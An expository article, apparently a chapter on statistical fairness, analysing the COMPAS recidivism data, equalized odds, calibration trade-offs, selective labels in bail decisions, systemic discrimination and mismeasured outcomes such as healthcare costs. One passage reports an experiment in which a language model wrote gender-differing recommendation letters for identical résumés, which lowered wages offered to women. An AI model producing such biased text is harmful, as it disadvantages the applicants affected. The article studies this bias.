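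ProPublica's criminal records ran until April 1, 2016, so nobody assessed after April 1, 2014 could have a full two years of follow-up. Larson and colleagues rightly removed such people if they had no new arrest, but kept the 998 who did. The file therefore had 44% too many people with a new arrest within two years. Removing the 998 lowers the overall re-arrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

Barenstein also gives corrected counts by race, and the other figures follow from them. In cells with two percentages, the first is for Black defendants and the second is for white defendants.

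| | ProPublica's file | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Re-arrest rate | 51.4% and 39.4% | 42.8% and 30.2% |
| Labelled higher risk | 58.8% and 34.8% | 56.5% and 31.8% |
| Outcome gap | 12.1 points | 12.6 points |
| Decision gap | 24.0 points | 24.7 points |
| False positive rate | 44.8% and 23.5% | 44.8% and 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% and 47.7% | 27.9% and 48.8% |
| New arrest among those labelled higher risk | 63.0% and 59.1% | 54.6% and 48.6% |
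| New arrest among those labelled low risk | 35.0% and 28.8% | 27.5% and 21.6% |

ProPublica's main finding still holds after the correction. The false positive rate doesn't change, because it uses only people with no new arrest and the correction removes none of them. The false negative rate barely changes, because the 998 people removed had almost the same mix of labels as the other people with a new arrest. The two gaps also barely change, because both groups' re-arrest rates fall by about 9 points. The identity for the two-level score is now 24.7 = 12.6 − 5.6 + 17.6.

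The correction changes Northpointe's figures more, because the company had used ProPublica's file without noticing the error. In the corrected data, 48% of all defendants labelled higher risk had no new arrest within two years, up from 39%. The racial difference in re-arrest rates among people with that label grows from 3.8 percentage points to 6.0. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a difference of at least 3.8 points about one time in twenty, and one of at least 6.0 points less than one time in a hundred. COMPAS is therefore further from equal predictive values than either side thought, although the difference is still evidence against the claim that the label exaggerates the risk of Black defendants compared with white ones.

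The correction also changes who seems to have been mislabelled. In ProPublica's file, fewer white defendants were labelled higher-risk than were re-arrested, while labels for Black defendants exceeded re-arrests by 7.4% of the group. In the corrected file, higher-risk labels exceed re-arrests in both groups, by 1.6% of white defendants and 13.7% of Black defendants. The decision gap is still 12 points larger than the outcome gap, but the surplus of labels for Black defendants now accounts for all of that difference, and the small surplus for white defendants slightly reduces it.

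The correction's effect on base rate tracking depends on the version of the criterion. The difference version is barely affected, because the outcome gap changes by only half a percentage point. The ratio version is affected more, because the Black re-arrest rate goes from 1.31 times the white rate to 1.42 times. With the conversion in the middle row of the earlier table, the ratio of average scores is 1.28 in ProPublica's file, close to the required 1.31. In the corrected file it is 1.30, well short of the required 1.42.

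Barenstein doubts that Northpointe made a similar mistake when it built COMPAS, though the development data are not public. The correction therefore applies to studies that used ProPublica's file and is not evidence that the COMPAS scores were wrong.

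## Comparing people with the same outcome

ProPublica's complaint about COMPAS compared Black and white defendants who had the same outcome, such as those with no new arrest. This comparison is appealing because it sets aside differences in outcomes between the groups. If one group repays its loans less often than another, a bank can cite that difference to explain why it lends to the group less often, but not to explain why it approves one person and rejects another when both would repay.

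### How equalized odds limits the decision gap

Equalized odds limits how large the decision gap can be. Let b be a group's base rate, TPR its true positive rate and FPR its false positive rate. Positive decisions go either to people with Y = 1 or to people with Y = 0, so:

P(D = 1) = TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × b

Under equalized odds, TPR and FPR are the same in both groups. Subtracting group 0's line from group 1's then removes the first FPR and leaves:

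decision gap = (TPR − FPR) × outcome gap

Both rates lie between 0 and 1, so the multiplier can't exceed 1 and the decision gap can't exceed the outcome gap. The two gaps are equal only if the rule is right about everyone. A rule that does no better than chance has TPR = FPR and accepts the same share of each group.

A rule that amplifies a gap therefore always violates equalized odds. In ProPublica's file, the gap in COMPAS labels was 24.0 points and the gap in new arrests was 12.1, so the error rates had to differ between the groups. Across all defendants, the true positive rate was 62.6% and the false positive rate was 32.3%. With those rates in both groups, the gap in labels would have been only 3.7 points.

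However, a rule with a small decision gap can still violate equalized odds. The bank's group-blind rule has a decision gap of 20 points, well below the outcome gap of 32. But it lends to 78% of repayers in group 1 and 73% in group 0, and to 39% of defaulters in group 1 and 31% in group 0.

The bank could satisfy equalized odds exactly by using the protected attribute and choosing some borrowers at random. The most accurate way is to lend to a random 97% of the people with x in group 1, and to everyone with x and a random 10% or so of the people without x in group 0. The bank would then accept 76% of repayers and 38% of defaulters in each group, and the decision gap would fall to 12 points. Only 67% of its decisions would be correct, compared with 74% for the group-aware cutoff and 70% for the blind one. It would also refuse a few people with a 70% chance of repaying while lending to others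 with a 10% chance.

### Why an accurate score can leave a gap

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan define two conditions for making the same comparison with scores. "Balance for the positive class" requires people with Y = 1 to have the same average score in each group, and "balance for the negative class" requires the same for people with Y = 0. The table shows these averages in the running example.

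| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Group-aware score, people who repay | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| Group-aware score, people who default | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Group-blind score, people who repay | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Group-blind score, people who default | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The group-aware score is calibrated within both groups but far from balanced. The blind score is close to balanced, although it is off by an average of 12 points for each group.

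Two people with x who will both repay can get different scores if they belong to different groups, because the bank can't see in advance who will repay. In group 0, such a person gets a score of 0.4, because 60% of the people who look the same to the bank will default. In group 1, the score is 0.7, because most of the people who look the same to the bank will repay.

Kleinberg and his co-authors proved that no method of scoring can avoid this conflict. Calibration within groups and the two balance conditions can all hold only if the score predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The proof takes a few lines. Let u be a group's average score among people with Y = 1, and v its average among people with Y = 0. If the score is calibrated, the group's overall average equals its base rate:

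b × u + (1 − b) × v = b

Solving for v gives:

v = (1 − u) × b / (1 − b)

For group 1, this is 0.39 × 0.54 / 0.46 = 0.46, as in the table. Balance requires u and v to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, b / (1 − b) differs too, so v can be the same only if u = 1. Every repayer then scores 1 and every defaulter scores 0, which is perfect prediction.

A second theorem shows that scores can come close to meeting all three conditions only when prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. Both theorems apply to any set of scores, including a human judge's estimates. *Inherent Trade-Offs* does not recommend which condition to give up.

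Equal base rates make the three conditions compatible but don't guarantee them. In Hedden's coin example, half the coins in each room land heads and the scores are calibrated. Yet the average score of people whose coins land heads is 0.69 in room A and 0.52 in room B, because the labels in room A are more informative.

A gap between people with the same outcome can therefore come from a prejudiced rule, from different base rates or from better information about one group. In the running example, repayers in group 0 do fare worse than repayers in group 1, but the gap alone doesn't show that the bank made a mistake, or that it could treat the two groups of repayers equally without making its scores less accurate.

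### How much of a gap can a difference in risk excuse?

If some gap in error rates is unavoidable, an auditor needs to know how much to tolerate. Menghani, McFowland and Neill (2023), in *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact*, propose letting the tolerance grow with the difference in risk. For two groups, with group 1 the riskier, their condition for false positives is:

FPR₁ − FPR₀ ≤ λ × (r₁ − r₀)

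Here r is the average true probability of the outcome among the members of a group who turned out not to have it, and a policymaker chooses λ. If λ is 0, the error rates must be equal. If λ is very large, any difference in risk permits any difference in error rates. A corresponding condition applies to true positives.

Their example resembles the hiring company's: everyone in one group has a 51% chance of reoffending, and everyone in the other has a 49% chance. At a cutoff of one half, the false positive rates are 100% and 0%, and excusing this would take a λ of 50. If the chances were 99% and 1%, a λ just above 1 would be enough. The value of λ comes from a judgment about costs:

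λ = (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative) / cost of unequal error rates

In the running example, the repayers' true chances of repaying differ by 29 points on average. The group-aware cutoff gives loans to 78% of the repayers in group 1 and none in group 0, so it requires a λ of 2.7. The blind rule has a gap of 5 points, so it requires a λ of only 0.17. The lottery described earlier, in which each person's chance of a loan equals their score, requires a λ of exactly 1. Menghani and colleagues prove a more general result about drawing the cutoff at random, but they are reluctant to recommend random cutoffs because similar people would get different results.

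They also tested the condition on the COMPAS data. With the same cutoff for everyone, the false positive rate was 44.8% for Black defendants and 22.0% for other defendants. These rates violated the condition for any λ below 3. Raising the cutoff for Black defendants and lowering it for other defendants brought the rates to 34.3% and 32.5%. The share of re-arrested Black defendants whom the test identified fell from 72.0% to 62.8%, while the share for other defendants rose from 49.3% to 61.0%.

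The proposal handles the 51% and 49% case sensibly, but it doesn't distinguish an unavoidable gap from one caused by prejudice. Suppose the bank used its blind rule and then turned away a third of the accepted applicants from group 0 out of prejudice. The gap among repayers would grow from 5 to 29 percentage points, which the proposal still allows when λ is 1. An auditor also has to estimate the true probabilities, often from the same records under suspicion.

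### Outcomes that nobody observes

Comparing people with the same outcome requires knowing everyone's outcome, but the decision itself often prevents this. A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail never learns whether that person would have come back to court. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It affects both the classifier, which is trained only on people who were accepted, and any later audit.

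In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) found a way round the problem for bail decisions in New York City. They studied 595,186 cases from 2008 to 2013, in which judges released 73% of the defendants before trial. The outcome is misconduct, meaning a missed court date or an arrest for a new crime, and the records show it only for the people released.

Their solution relies on the city's use of a rota to assign judges. Among defendants arrested at the same time and place, chance largely decides who sees which judge, so the judges get similar mixes of defendants. If a judge released everyone, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would be the rate for all defendants. No such judge exists, but some released 85% or more. Arnold and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the defendants that judge released.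 They then extended the curve for each race to a release rate of 100%.

An estimated 34.6% of white defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants would commit misconduct if released, an outcome gap of 9.0 points. Among the people whom judges actually released, the gap was 6.6 points.

Next they built an algorithm of their own. It learned from the released defendants' charges and criminal records, without race, ethnicity or gender, and they set its cutoff so that it also recommended releasing 73%. Its release rate was 10.4 points higher for white defendants than for Black defendants. To find how much of this gap remained between people with the same potential for misconduct, they averaged two gaps:

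Δ = (gap among people who would not commit misconduct) × (1 − m) + (gap among people who would) × m

Here m is the share of all defendants who would commit misconduct. The result was 7.9 points, or 76% of the raw gap. The summary of the 2020 working paper rounds the difference to 8 points and gives the share as 77%. The same formula gives 20.6 of the 24.0 points in ProPublica's COMPAS file.

Most of the average disparity comes from the algorithm's greater leniency towards white defendants who would go on to miss court or be arrested. The published estimates imply that, among people who would commit such misconduct, the algorithm recommends releasing about 65% of white defendants and 49% of Black defendants. Among people who would not, it recommends releasing about 85% of white defendants and 83% of Black defendants, a gap that Arnold and colleagues could not distinguish from zero.

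The 7.9-point gap also does not show that the algorithm exaggerates Black defendants' risk. By the theorem above, a calibrated score would also have left a gap, since the base rates differ and nobody can predict misconduct perfectly. Arnold and colleagues found that among defendants with the same recommendation, white defendants tended to have lower misconduct rates than Black defendants. As with the COMPAS labels, one test suggests bias against Black defendants and the other suggests the opposite.

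The finding is fairly robust. Curves of different shapes gave estimates between 7.9 and 8.6 points, and a simpler algorithm modelled on a widely used bail tool gave 6.7 points out of a raw gap of 9.1. All of these estimates depend on the curve continuing smoothly beyond the most lenient judges, which nobody can check directly. An audit that ignored the detained defendants would have given an estimate only 1.2 points lower, so selective labels had little effect on this measurement.

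In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) applied the method to the judges. The judges' release rates differed by 6.8 percentage points between white and Black defendants, and by 4.2 points between white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. By this measure, the judges had a smaller gap than the algorithm, although both released the same share of defendants.

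The study also shows why the usual statistical controls can mislead. A raw comparison of release rates doesn't adjust for real differences in risk, so the 6.8-point gap is too high. The researchers then also held criminal history and type of charge constant, which reduced the 4.2-point gap to 3.5. Those controls hide any disparity that arises through the criminal record, for example when heavier policing leads to a longer record.

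### When one rule makes every decision

A bank that uses the same rule for everyone has no equivalent of lenient judges to learn from. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that an audit of accepted applicants can fail badly in this situation. Among people who got a loan, the true positive rate is 100% in every group by definition, so a bank that checks only its borrowers will always find equal rates.

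The bank could instead use a model to fill in the missing outcomes. The outcome gap it sees will then be:

observed gap = true gap + (r₁ × e₁ − r₀ × e₀)

Here r is the share of a group that the bank refuses, and e is the average amount by which the model overstates repayment among those refused. The blind rule refuses everyone without x, which is 40% of group 1 and 60% of group 0. If the bank fills in their outcomes with the blind score of 0.18, it understates repayment by 12 points among those refused in group 1 and overstates it by 8 points in group 0. The observed gap in the bank's records is then 32 − 4.8 − 4.8 = 22.4 points, almost a third smaller than the true gap.

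These errors can build up over time because loans also affect borrowers' credit. In one of Valdrighi and colleagues' simulations, an applicant's credit score rises after repaying a loan and falls after defaulting. They used trial and error to train several programs to lend profitably. Three were also meant to keep the groups' true positive rates within 5 points of each other, but fairness could be measured only among accepted applicants. These three ended with gaps of 30 to 41 points, about the same as a program trained only for profit.

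The researchers' own method reached a gap of 3 points. It fills in missing outcomes with a model, gives more weight to past borrowers who resemble the people now refused, and penalises the lender for making accepted and refused applicants too different. In practice, the lender accepts some risky applicants, partly to find out whether they repay. This was expensive, as the lender started with 1,000 units of money and finished with about 1,250, while the less fair programs finished with about 1,630.

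The method requires every kind of applicant to have some chance of acceptance, although it still worked in the lending simulation when the researchers relaxed this requirement slightly. It did less well in a simulation of school admissions, where the aim was to make the groups equally qualified. The gap stayed at 12 points, and no other program did better. The simulations start from real data but use very simple rules for how people change, so the exact figures are weak evidence about real lenders.

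### Tracing the gap to the inputs

An auditor who finds a gap between people with the same outcome will want to know which information produced it. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, give a formula for scores that are weighted sums of their inputs, as many bail scores are:

Δ = Γ₁β₁ + Γ₂β₂ + … + Γₖβₖ

Among people with the same outcome, Δ is the difference in average score between groups, and each Γ is the difference between the groups in one input. Each β is the weight of that input in the score. An input adds to the gap only if the groups differ on it and it has a nonzero weight.

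The bank's blind score has one input, x. It is 0.18 for people without x and 0.58 for people with x, so the weight on x is 0.40. Among repayers, 77.8% of group 1 and 72.7% of group 0 have x, a difference of 5.1 points. Multiplying this difference by 0.40 gives 2 points, which is the difference between 0.49 and 0.47 in the earlier table.

Arnold and colleagues used the New York data to build a conventional risk score from 12 inputs about the charge and the defendant's record. The score was 2.5 points (8%) higher for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Nearly all the inputs contributed to this gap. For example, a previous felony conviction raised the score, and Black defendants were more likely to have one than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

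Subtracting Γ from each input for every Black defendant before training removed the gap in scores between Black and white defendants with the same outcome. For example, if Black defendants had on average 0.1 more convictions than white defendants with the same outcome, each Black defendant's count would go down by 0.1. The score built from the adjusted inputs had an average squared error 12.1% lower than the conventional score's.

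Arnold and colleagues call this a rare "free lunch", but the lower error and the removal of the racial gap came from different changes. The conventional score had been trained only on released defendants. Correcting for that, using the judges as before, reduced the error by 12.5% but barely changed the racial gap. Adjusting the inputs then removed the gap and slightly reduced accuracy.

The adjusted score is also different for a Black and a white defendant with identical files, which carries its own legal risk. Because the two groups' misconduct rates differ, the score can't be calibrated within both groups. Arnold and colleagues accept that a score that is fair by their definition will usually be biased by at least one other definition.

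They suggest that biased policing and prosecution could explain why Black defendants have more convictions than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. That is plausible, but the formula can't establish it. The bank records x correctly for everyone, yet x is more common among group 1's repayers than among group 0's. When an input differs between groups among people with the same outcome, the difference shows how the gap reaches the score, but finding its cause requires other evidence.

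### Direct and systemic discrimination

Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025), in *Systemic Discrimination*, try to supply some of that evidence. They call discrimination direct when a decision-maker treats two people with identical files differently because of their group, and systemic when someone else's earlier direct discrimination has changed the files. A manager who hires purely on experience may not discriminate directly, but will still pass on the effects of earlier employers' refusal to hire Black workers. They also allow for differences that arise outside the decisions under study, which count as neither direct nor systemic discrimination.

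How much discrimination a study finds depends on what it holds fixed. An earlier version of the paper describes three hypothetical economists studying whether doctors recommend cancer screening equally often for Black and white patients. A nurse writes up each patient's history, and the doctor then reads the file.

- The first economist compares patients with the same file and finds slight discrimination against white patients.
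- The second compares patients who told the nurse the same things. The nurse describes white patients' histories in more serious language, so this economist finds slight discrimination against Black patients.
- The third compares patients who have the same cancer status and finds much more discrimination against Black patients, who are less likely to know their family's medical history.

All three economists can be right. The doctor partly corrects for the nurse's bias, and the nurse can't record what a patient doesn't know. Only the third compares people with the same outcome.

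That version also gives a formula that splits the gap between equally qualified people into a direct part and a part that comes through their files. The bank's blind rule gives identical files the same decision, so its 5-point gap among repayers comes entirely through the files. That gap would count as systemic discrimination if, for instance, employers had kept members of group 0 out of the steady jobs that x records.

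For the group-aware rule, the formula allows two orders of calculation, and they divide the gap differently. The rule accepts 78% of group 1's repayers and none of group 0's. If we give group 1's repayers group 0's treatment, the bank refuses them all, so the whole 78-point gap is direct. If we instead give group 0's repayers group 1's treatment, 73% of them get loans, so 73 points are direct and the other 5 come from differences in the files.

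Bohren and colleagues measured both kinds of discrimination in two experiments. In the first, they sent fictitious applications to car businesses. Among applicants with no experience, those with distinctively white names were 13 percentage points more likely to get a callback than those with distinctively Black names. Among applicants with some experience, the difference was 4 points. But experience raised the callback rate by 10 points, and white applicants would have had more chances to get it. Using these results, counts of local job openings, and a survey of managers about how often callbacks lead to jobs, the researchers estimated that about half of the discrimination in the second round of hiring was systemic, which a study comparing only experienced applicants with identical résumés would have missed.

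In the second experiment, a language model wrote recommendation letters for identical résumés with male or female names, and the language of the letters differed by gender. Real hiring managers then assessed the applications. On average, they offered applicants with male names and letters written for men 21% higher hypothetical wages than applicants with female names and letters written for women. When both groups had letters written for men, the differences in wages and hiring were not statistically significant. The managers showed little direct discrimination, but the bias in the model's letters affected their decisions.

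Telling decision-makers about such a bias may not be enough to correct it. In an experiment reported in the earlier version, hiring managers learned that Black applicants had less experience on their résumés because previous employers had discriminated against them. The managers still rated those applicants lower, mostly because of the missing experience.

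## When the recorded outcome is not the quantity that matters

Comparing people with the same outcome works only if the data record the outcome correctly. In the COMPAS data, Y is a new arrest, but a judge deciding whom to release cares about new crimes, and many crimes never lead to an arrest. If police catch offenders from one group more often than offenders from another, part of the outcome gap comes from policing. A score that reproduces the outcome gap exactly will also reproduce that part.

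To keep the two apart, we can call the difference between the groups in the target quantity Y* the target gap:

target gap = P(Y* = 1 | A = 1) − P(Y* = 1 | A = 0)

### Equal offending, unequal arrests

Suppose 30% of the defendants in each of two equally large groups commit another crime within two years. Half of each group is under 25, and 50% of these younger defendants reoffend, compared with 10% of the rest. Police arrest 60% of the reoffenders in group 1 but only 30% of those in group 0, and they arrest no one who hasn't reoffended. The re-arrest rate is then 18% in group 1 and 9% in group 0. The outcome gap, which is the difference in re-arrest rates, is 9 points, while the target gap, which is the difference in reoffending rates, is zero.

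The best group-aware score for predicting arrest is 0.30 for younger members of group 1 and 0.06 for older ones. In group 0, it is 0.15 for younger members and 0.03 for older ones. This score is calibrated within groups, and the score gap equals the outcome gap. Yet each member of group 1 scores twice as high as a member of group 0 who is just as likely to reoffend. A judge who detains everyone above 0.2 will detain half of group 1 and nobody in group 0.

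Leaving out the group helps here. The blind score is 0.225 for younger people and 0.045 for older people in both groups. Both are far below the true rates of reoffending, but they no longer favour group 0. Dropping race made the breast cancer model worse because its recorded outcome was reliable, whereas here the group mostly carries information about the police. Leaving out the group would help less if the score used past arrests instead of age, because the same policing would have affected those arrests too.

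A faulty record also misleads auditors. Suppose the court labels everyone under 25 high risk, whatever their group. The two groups offend at the same rate at every age, so this rule has the same error rates and predictive values for both. An auditor who measured offending by arrest records would wrongly conclude that the rule performs differently for the two groups.

| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
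| Labelled high risk | 50% | 50% |
| High-risk people who reoffend | 50% | 50% |
| High-risk people with a new arrest | 30% | 15% |
| False positive rate, counting crimes | 35.7% | 35.7% |
| False positive rate, counting arrests | 42.7% | 46.7% |

An auditor with only the arrest records would wrongly conclude that the label understates the risk of group 1 and raises more false alarms in group 0. The difference between arrest and reoffending matters for both sides of the COMPAS dispute. If police were more likely to arrest Black reoffenders, Northpointe's figures on new arrests among people labelled higher risk could be correct even if the label exaggerated the risk of Black defendants.

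A faulty record can also hide a real gap. If 20% of group 1 and 40% of group 0 reoffended, the same police would re-arrest 12% of each group.

### Two assumptions about the record

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, describe this problem using three "spaces". The construct space holds the qualities we would like to base a decision on, the observed space holds what we can measure, and the decision space holds the results. For example, a college might want applicants with grit, but it can only observe their answers to a questionnaire about grit. Since nobody can observe the construct space, any claim that a decision is fair depends on an assumption about that space.

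One such assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the distance between any two people in the construct space differs from their distance in the observed space by no more than some small number, such as 0.01. The other, "we're all equal", is that all groups have similar abilities for the task, so any sizeable gap in the record comes from how people were measured or treated. According to *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Friedler and colleagues use "structural bias" to mean a skew between groups that arises in going from the construct space to the observed space.

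Friedler and colleagues argue that the two assumptions lead to different kinds of fairness. A guarantee that similar people will get similar decisions requires "what you see is what you get", because an algorithm can compare people only by their measurements. Methods for removing differences between groups rely on "we're all equal". They think much of the disagreement among researchers comes from leaving these assumptions unstated.

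The meaning of "we're all equal" depends on when we measure people. Friedler and colleagues ask whether a college should treat intelligence as fixed at birth or changeable. Two groups could have equal potential at birth but be unequally prepared at 18 because one went to worse schools. *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) defines the construct as the grade a student should have received if there had been no discrimination. That may be the right quantity for awarding a prize, but a college deciding who needs extra teaching has to know how well prepared its students actually are.

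### Amplification measured against the target

*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (Yeom and Tschantz, 2021) uses the two assumptions to explain why people favour different fairness criteria. It applies simplified versions of them to the outcome being predicted. One is that Y* is independent of the protected attribute, and the other is that Y* = Y.

Yeom and Tschantz measure amplification against the target gap instead of the outcome gap. For a yes/no decision, a classifier has "disparity amplification" if:

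|decision gap| > |target gap|

A classifier whose decisions always matched the target quantity would have a decision gap equal to the target gap. Aiming for accuracy can therefore justify a gap of that size, but not a larger one. Because the absolute value bars keep only the size of each gap, this definition, unlike base rate tracking, would still be satisfied if the bank kept a 32-point gap but reversed its direction.

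Yeom and Tschantz say that an assumption supports a criterion if, when the assumption is true:

- no classifier that meets the criterion has disparity amplification
- a perfect classifier, which always matches the target quantity, meets the criterion

"We're all equal" supports demographic parity. A decision gap of zero can never be larger than the target gap, and if the groups are equal, a perfect classifier accepts the same share of each. If the groups are not equal, demographic parity forces the classifier to make mistakes. Its accuracy, averaged over the two groups, can be at most:

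1 − ½ × |target gap|

If the bank's repayment records are sound, its target gap is 32 points and the limit is 84%. Even a bank that knew exactly who would repay could not exceed that limit. If it lent to the 54% of group 1 who would repay, it would also have to lend to 54% of group 0, and 32% of group 0 would receive loans and default.

The assumption "what you see is what you get" supports equalized odds. Under equalized odds, the decision gap equals the outcome gap multiplied by TPR − FPR, so it can't exceed the outcome gap. If the record is accurate, the outcome gap is also the target gap. A perfect classifier also satisfies equalized odds, because it makes no mistakes in either group. But if the record is wrong, the decision gap can exceed the target gap even under equalized odds. In the policing example, a program that predicted every arrest correctly would satisfy equalized odds on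 the arrest records, yet it would flag 18% of group 1 and 9% of group 0, although the two groups offend at the same rate.

### Why equal predictive values allow any gap

Predictive parity requires people with the same decision to have the same rate of Y = 1 in both groups. Suppose that in each group a share p of the people accepted repay, and a share q of the people refused would have repaid. Each group's base rate is then:

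P(Y = 1) = p × P(D = 1) + q × P(D = 0)

Subtracting one group's line from the other's gives:

outcome gap = (p − q) × decision gap

This is the equalized odds formula with the outcome and the decision swapped, and it has the opposite effect. Since p − q can't be more than 1, the decision gap must be at least as large as the outcome gap, and it can be as large as 100 points.

For example, suppose 54% of group 1 and 22% of group 0 would repay a loan, and a bank lends to 99% of group 1 and 1% of group 0. This satisfies predictive parity if, in each group, 54.3% of the people accepted and 21.7% of the people refused would repay. A bank that knows only x doesn't have enough information to find the few people in group 0 who repay that often. But the criterion allows a gap of 98 points in decisions when the gap in outcomes is 32 points.

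By the same formula, COMPAS would have needed a larger gap in labels between Black and white defendants to have equal predictive values. In ProPublica's file, 61.4% of defendants labeled higher-risk and 31.2% of those labeled lower-risk were re-arrested. For these rates to hold within each group, the gap in the share labeled higher-risk would have had to be about 40 points instead of 24.

Calibration is stricter, since it makes the score gap equal to the target gap when the record is accurate. Yeom and Tschantz do not consider this enough, because a cutoff can still enlarge the gap almost without limit, as it did for the hiring company.

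### Between the two assumptions

Yeom and Tschantz doubt that either assumption is often true in practice, so they propose a range of assumptions between them. A number α, from 0 to 1, gives the fraction of the recorded gap that is real:

|target gap| = α × |outcome gap|

If α is 0, the groups are equal. If α is 1, the recorded gap is the right size, although the record may still be wrong about individuals. The matching test is:

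|decision gap| ≤ α × |outcome gap|

The table shows how large α would have to be for some of the rules described earlier to pass.

| Rule | Decision gap | Outcome gap | Smallest α that allows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, equalized odds | 12 | 32 | 0.38 |
| Bank, group-blind cutoff | 20 | 32 | 0.63 |
| Bank, group-aware cutoff | 60 | 32 | none |
| COMPAS labels | 24.0 | 12.1 | none |

The COMPAS labels fail the test for every α. People who disagree about how much of the gap in arrests reflects a gap in crime could therefore agree that the labels amplify the gap in crime, as long as they think it is no larger than the gap in arrests.

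The test may allow amplification if α is set too high, and it limits accuracy if α is set too low. A bank that used 0.5 when the true value was 1 could be right at most 92% of the time, even with perfect information. Yeom and Tschantz would leave the choice of α to "social research and public dialogue".

Values of α from 0 to 1 don't cover records that understate a gap or reverse it. When 20% of group 1 and 40% of group 0 reoffended but both groups had a re-arrest rate of 12%, the gap in recorded outcomes was zero, so no value of α could turn it into the true gap of 20 points.

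### How much the argument establishes

Yeom and Tschantz accept that their definition often can't be tested, because the target quantity is usually unobservable. They see its value in organising the tests that can be done. An earlier version, *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory* (2018), describes the definition as a way to incriminate a model but not necessarily to absolve it. The definition also makes some disputes easier to settle. Two people who argue about demographic parity and equalized odds may agree about what fairness requires and disagree only about how accurate the records are, which evidence can help resolve.

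The case for demographic parity is stronger than that for equalized odds. If the groups are equal, any decision gap is amplification, so only demographic parity avoids it. Equalized odds avoids amplification if the record is accurate, but so does the looser test with α = 1, which a perfect classifier also passes. This argument alone therefore gives someone who trusts the record no reason to insist on equalized odds. Yeom and Tschantz acknowledge that the looser test allows more useful classifiers.

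The argument also relies on perfect classifiers, which hardly exist. Even the bank's most accurate rule, the group-aware cutoff, amplifies the gap, because the bank can't tell for certain who will repay. Yeom and Tschantz treat amplification as a reason to investigate, and say one possible explanation is that the classifier needs better features.

The definition also misses some obvious unfairness. If half of each group deserved a loan, a bank could decide every case correctly in one group and every case wrongly in the other without creating a decision gap. A bank could also match the target gap exactly by holding a lottery that gave loans to 54% of group 1 and 22% of group 0, without considering who would repay.

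Yeom and Tschantz offer a stronger definition that catches the lottery, by asking how much the decision depends on the target quantity. When the target quantity is also yes or no, a classifier has disparity amplification under this version if:

|decision gap| > |TPR − FPR| × |target gap|

Here TPR and FPR are the acceptance rates, across both groups together, of people with Y* = 1 and people with Y* = 0. If the repayment records are accurate, the bank's blind rule lends to 76% of all repayers and 34% of all defaulters, so its gap may be at most 13.6 points. Its actual gap of 20 points is acceptable under the basic definition but not under this one.

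Yeom and Tschantz also accept that amplification can sometimes be fair, for instance when it benefits an oppressed group and helps correct a historical wrong.

A causal argument supports part of the same conclusion. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, consider a case in which race affects whether the authorities report and prosecute a crime, but not whether a person commits one. They show that in this case a classifier is counterfactually fair, meaning its prediction would stay the same if the person's race were different, if and only if it satisfies demographic parity. Such a classifier may not be the most accurate one for predicting crime, since that depends on how crimes come to be recorded.

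### Predicting the cost of care instead of illness

The best-known example of a misleading record comes from American health care. Hospitals use commercial software to choose patients for programmes that give extra attention to people with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used piece of this software. By industry estimates, tools of this kind assess about 200 million people a year.

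The researchers obtained the programme's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, along with insurance claims, diagnoses and laboratory results. Patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

The software did not use race. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients with a median score, the average cost was $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. An auditor who compared the scores with the recorded outcome would have found little wrong.

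The researchers then compared the scores with patients' health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. These gaps arose because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including difficulty getting to a clinic, mistrust of doctors and discrimination by doctors.

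In this case, recorded costs understated the difference in health between the groups. Black patients cost 12% more than White patients on average but had 58% more chronic conditions.

To estimate the effect on admission to the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

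They also trained three new programs that differed only in the outcome they predicted: total cost, the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, or the number of active chronic conditions. Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled Black patients' share of the highest-risk group, from 14.1% to 26.7%. The program that predicted chronic conditions was worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the program that predicted total cost.

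Doctors corrected very little of this. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%. If it had picked the patients with the most predicted illness among those with similar scores, it would have been 26.9%.

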